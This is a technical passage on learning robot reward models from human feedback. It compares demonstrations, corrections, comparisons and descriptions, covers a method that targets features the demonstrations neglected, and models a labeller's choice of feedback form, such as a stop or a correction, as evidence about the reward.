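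Descriptions and comparisons of descriptions generally produced the best agents, although demonstrations worked best for a simulated swimming robot. Both forms of description feedback are hard to collect from people, who would have to judge abstract groups of states. Reward models trained on demonstrations and corrections matched the true reward less closely than the others, but could still train good agents. On a simulated humanoid, agents came close to expert performance when trained on rewards that correlated poorly with the true reward. A reward model's fit to the true reward is therefore an unreliable guide to which feedback to collect.

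Averaging the six reward models gave mixed results. For a running robot called HalfCheetah, the average matched the best single type. For the two-legged Walker2d, it did no better than a typical single type and sometimes did worse. Giving less weight to uncertain models didn't reliably fix this. Preliminary tests suggested that using a selection of types can beat using all six.

When reward models are averaged, a badly trained one still affects the result. Mehta and Losey instead trained one reward model on demonstrations, corrections and comparisons, so its scores had to account for all the feedback. A shared reward also worked well in Baur and colleagues' gridworld, but the environments were too different to show that sharing a model is always better than averaging.

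The experiments with six types of feedback don't establish which type to use at which stage, because all the feedback existed before the agents began training. They also compared equal numbers of answers, although 10,000 demonstrations would usually take people far more effort than 10,000 ratings.

### Asking about what the demonstrations missed

Training usually moves from demonstrations to comparisons for the whole reward at once, but a person may demonstrate one feature well and neglect another. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (October 2026), Merker and colleagues had the robot refine only the parts of the reward that the demonstrations had left unclear.

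Suppose the owner carefully steers the cup around the laptop but, without thinking about it, keeps passing close to a colleague. A standard learner may infer that the owner likes being close to the colleague. If it assigns this a 95% probability, and each answer has an 88% chance of being right, the probability will still be 72% after one correct answer, and it will take three correct answers to raise the probability of the truth to 95%. A learner that started at 50% would assign the truth a probability of 88% after one correct answer and 98% after two.

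Merker and colleagues' method sorts features into three groups. It uses how much a feature varies across the demonstrations to detect which ones the person neglected, and a language model to identify those that are irrelevant to the task. It then edits the robot's belief for each group:

| Feature | What the robot believes before asking |
|---|---|
| Demonstrated carefully | What the demonstrations implied |
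| Relevant but neglected | Nothing, so any weight is possible |
| Irrelevant to the task | The weight is probably close to zero |

The robot then chooses comparisons by information gain as usual. Because most of its uncertainty now concerns the neglected features, its questions focus on them without further instruction.

In simulations of a robot arm carrying a utensil near a stove or coffee near a laptop, the robot started with ten demonstrations that neglected one or two features. The edited belief led to 13% higher reward than the standard method after five questions and 11% higher after ten. The largest gain, 31%, came after four questions in one stove test. Most of the benefit seemed to come from discarding misleading evidence about neglected features, since a version that only removed irrelevant features improved less.

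In the 12-person study, the edited belief also improved the learned reward (p < 0.001), and it helped more when the robot told people which feature it was unsure about. However, the researchers gave the robot the correct grouping of features in that study. In simulation, the robot sometimes misclassified a well-demonstrated feature as neglected, so it discarded good evidence and needed extra comparisons to recover it.

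This approach chooses the form separately for each feature. A robot may be ready for fine comparisons about the colleague while it can already rely on the demonstrations for the laptop. The approach also gives a reason to start with demonstrations even if they aren't good, provided the robot can tell which parts to ignore.

### When the labeller chooses

A person watching a robot can often see at once whether it needs a small correction, a new demonstration or an emergency stop. Letting them choose uses knowledge that the robot lacks, and the choice is itself evidence about the reward. Jeon and colleagues call it a "meta-choice" and model it with the same rule as other feedback. If r is the reward and C₁ to Cₙ are the available forms, the probability of choosing form Cᵢ is

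$$P(C_i \mid r) = \frac{e^{\beta_0\, \mathbb{E}[r \mid C_i]}}{\sum_j e^{\beta_0\, \mathbb{E}[r \mid C_j]}}$$

The expected reward, E[r | Cᵢ], averages over what the person would probably do with that form. The coefficient β₀ measures how reliably they pick the form that leads to the better outcome.

Suppose the arm is heading over the laptop, and the owner can stop it or push it onto a path that delivers the cup but still passes near the keyboard. The robot assigns equal probability to the owner caring most about delivery and caring most about protecting the laptop. A stop is worth 0 in either case, while a push is worth 1 if delivery matters most and −1 if the laptop does. With β₀ = 2, the owner's choice to stop the arm instead of pushing it raises the probability that the laptop matters most from 50% to 88%. A robot that modelled stopping as the owner's only way to intervene would miss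 this evidence.

Jeon and colleagues simulated a similar choice in a gridworld with lava. In one layout, every available correction still crossed the lava, so stopping the agent was the best option. A learner that considered the rejected corrections became more confident that lava was bad. In another layout, the person corrected the agent instead of stopping it, which showed that reaching the goal mattered. In both cases, this learner had lower regret than one that considered only the feedback given, and its advantage grew as β₀ rose.

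People also choose a form for reasons unrelated to the reward. The owner may press the stop button because it is closer than the arm, or because pushing the arm is tiring. Users in Jain and colleagues' study moved waypoints by hand more often on harder tasks, so their choice partly reflected the task's difficulty as well as the outcome they wanted. A learner could subtract the effort of each form from its expected reward, but it would have to estimate that effort for each person.

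A learner that ignores the person's choice of feedback form loses evidence, but one that misinterprets the choice can do worse. When the simulated person chose between forms at random and the learner assumed a deliberate choice, the learner formed badly distorted beliefs and had high regret. When the person did choose deliberately, errors in the assumed β₀ changed the learner's beliefs very little. Jeon and colleagues therefore advise dropping the assumption for people who choose between forms poorly, since the robot can still learn from the correction or stop command they give.
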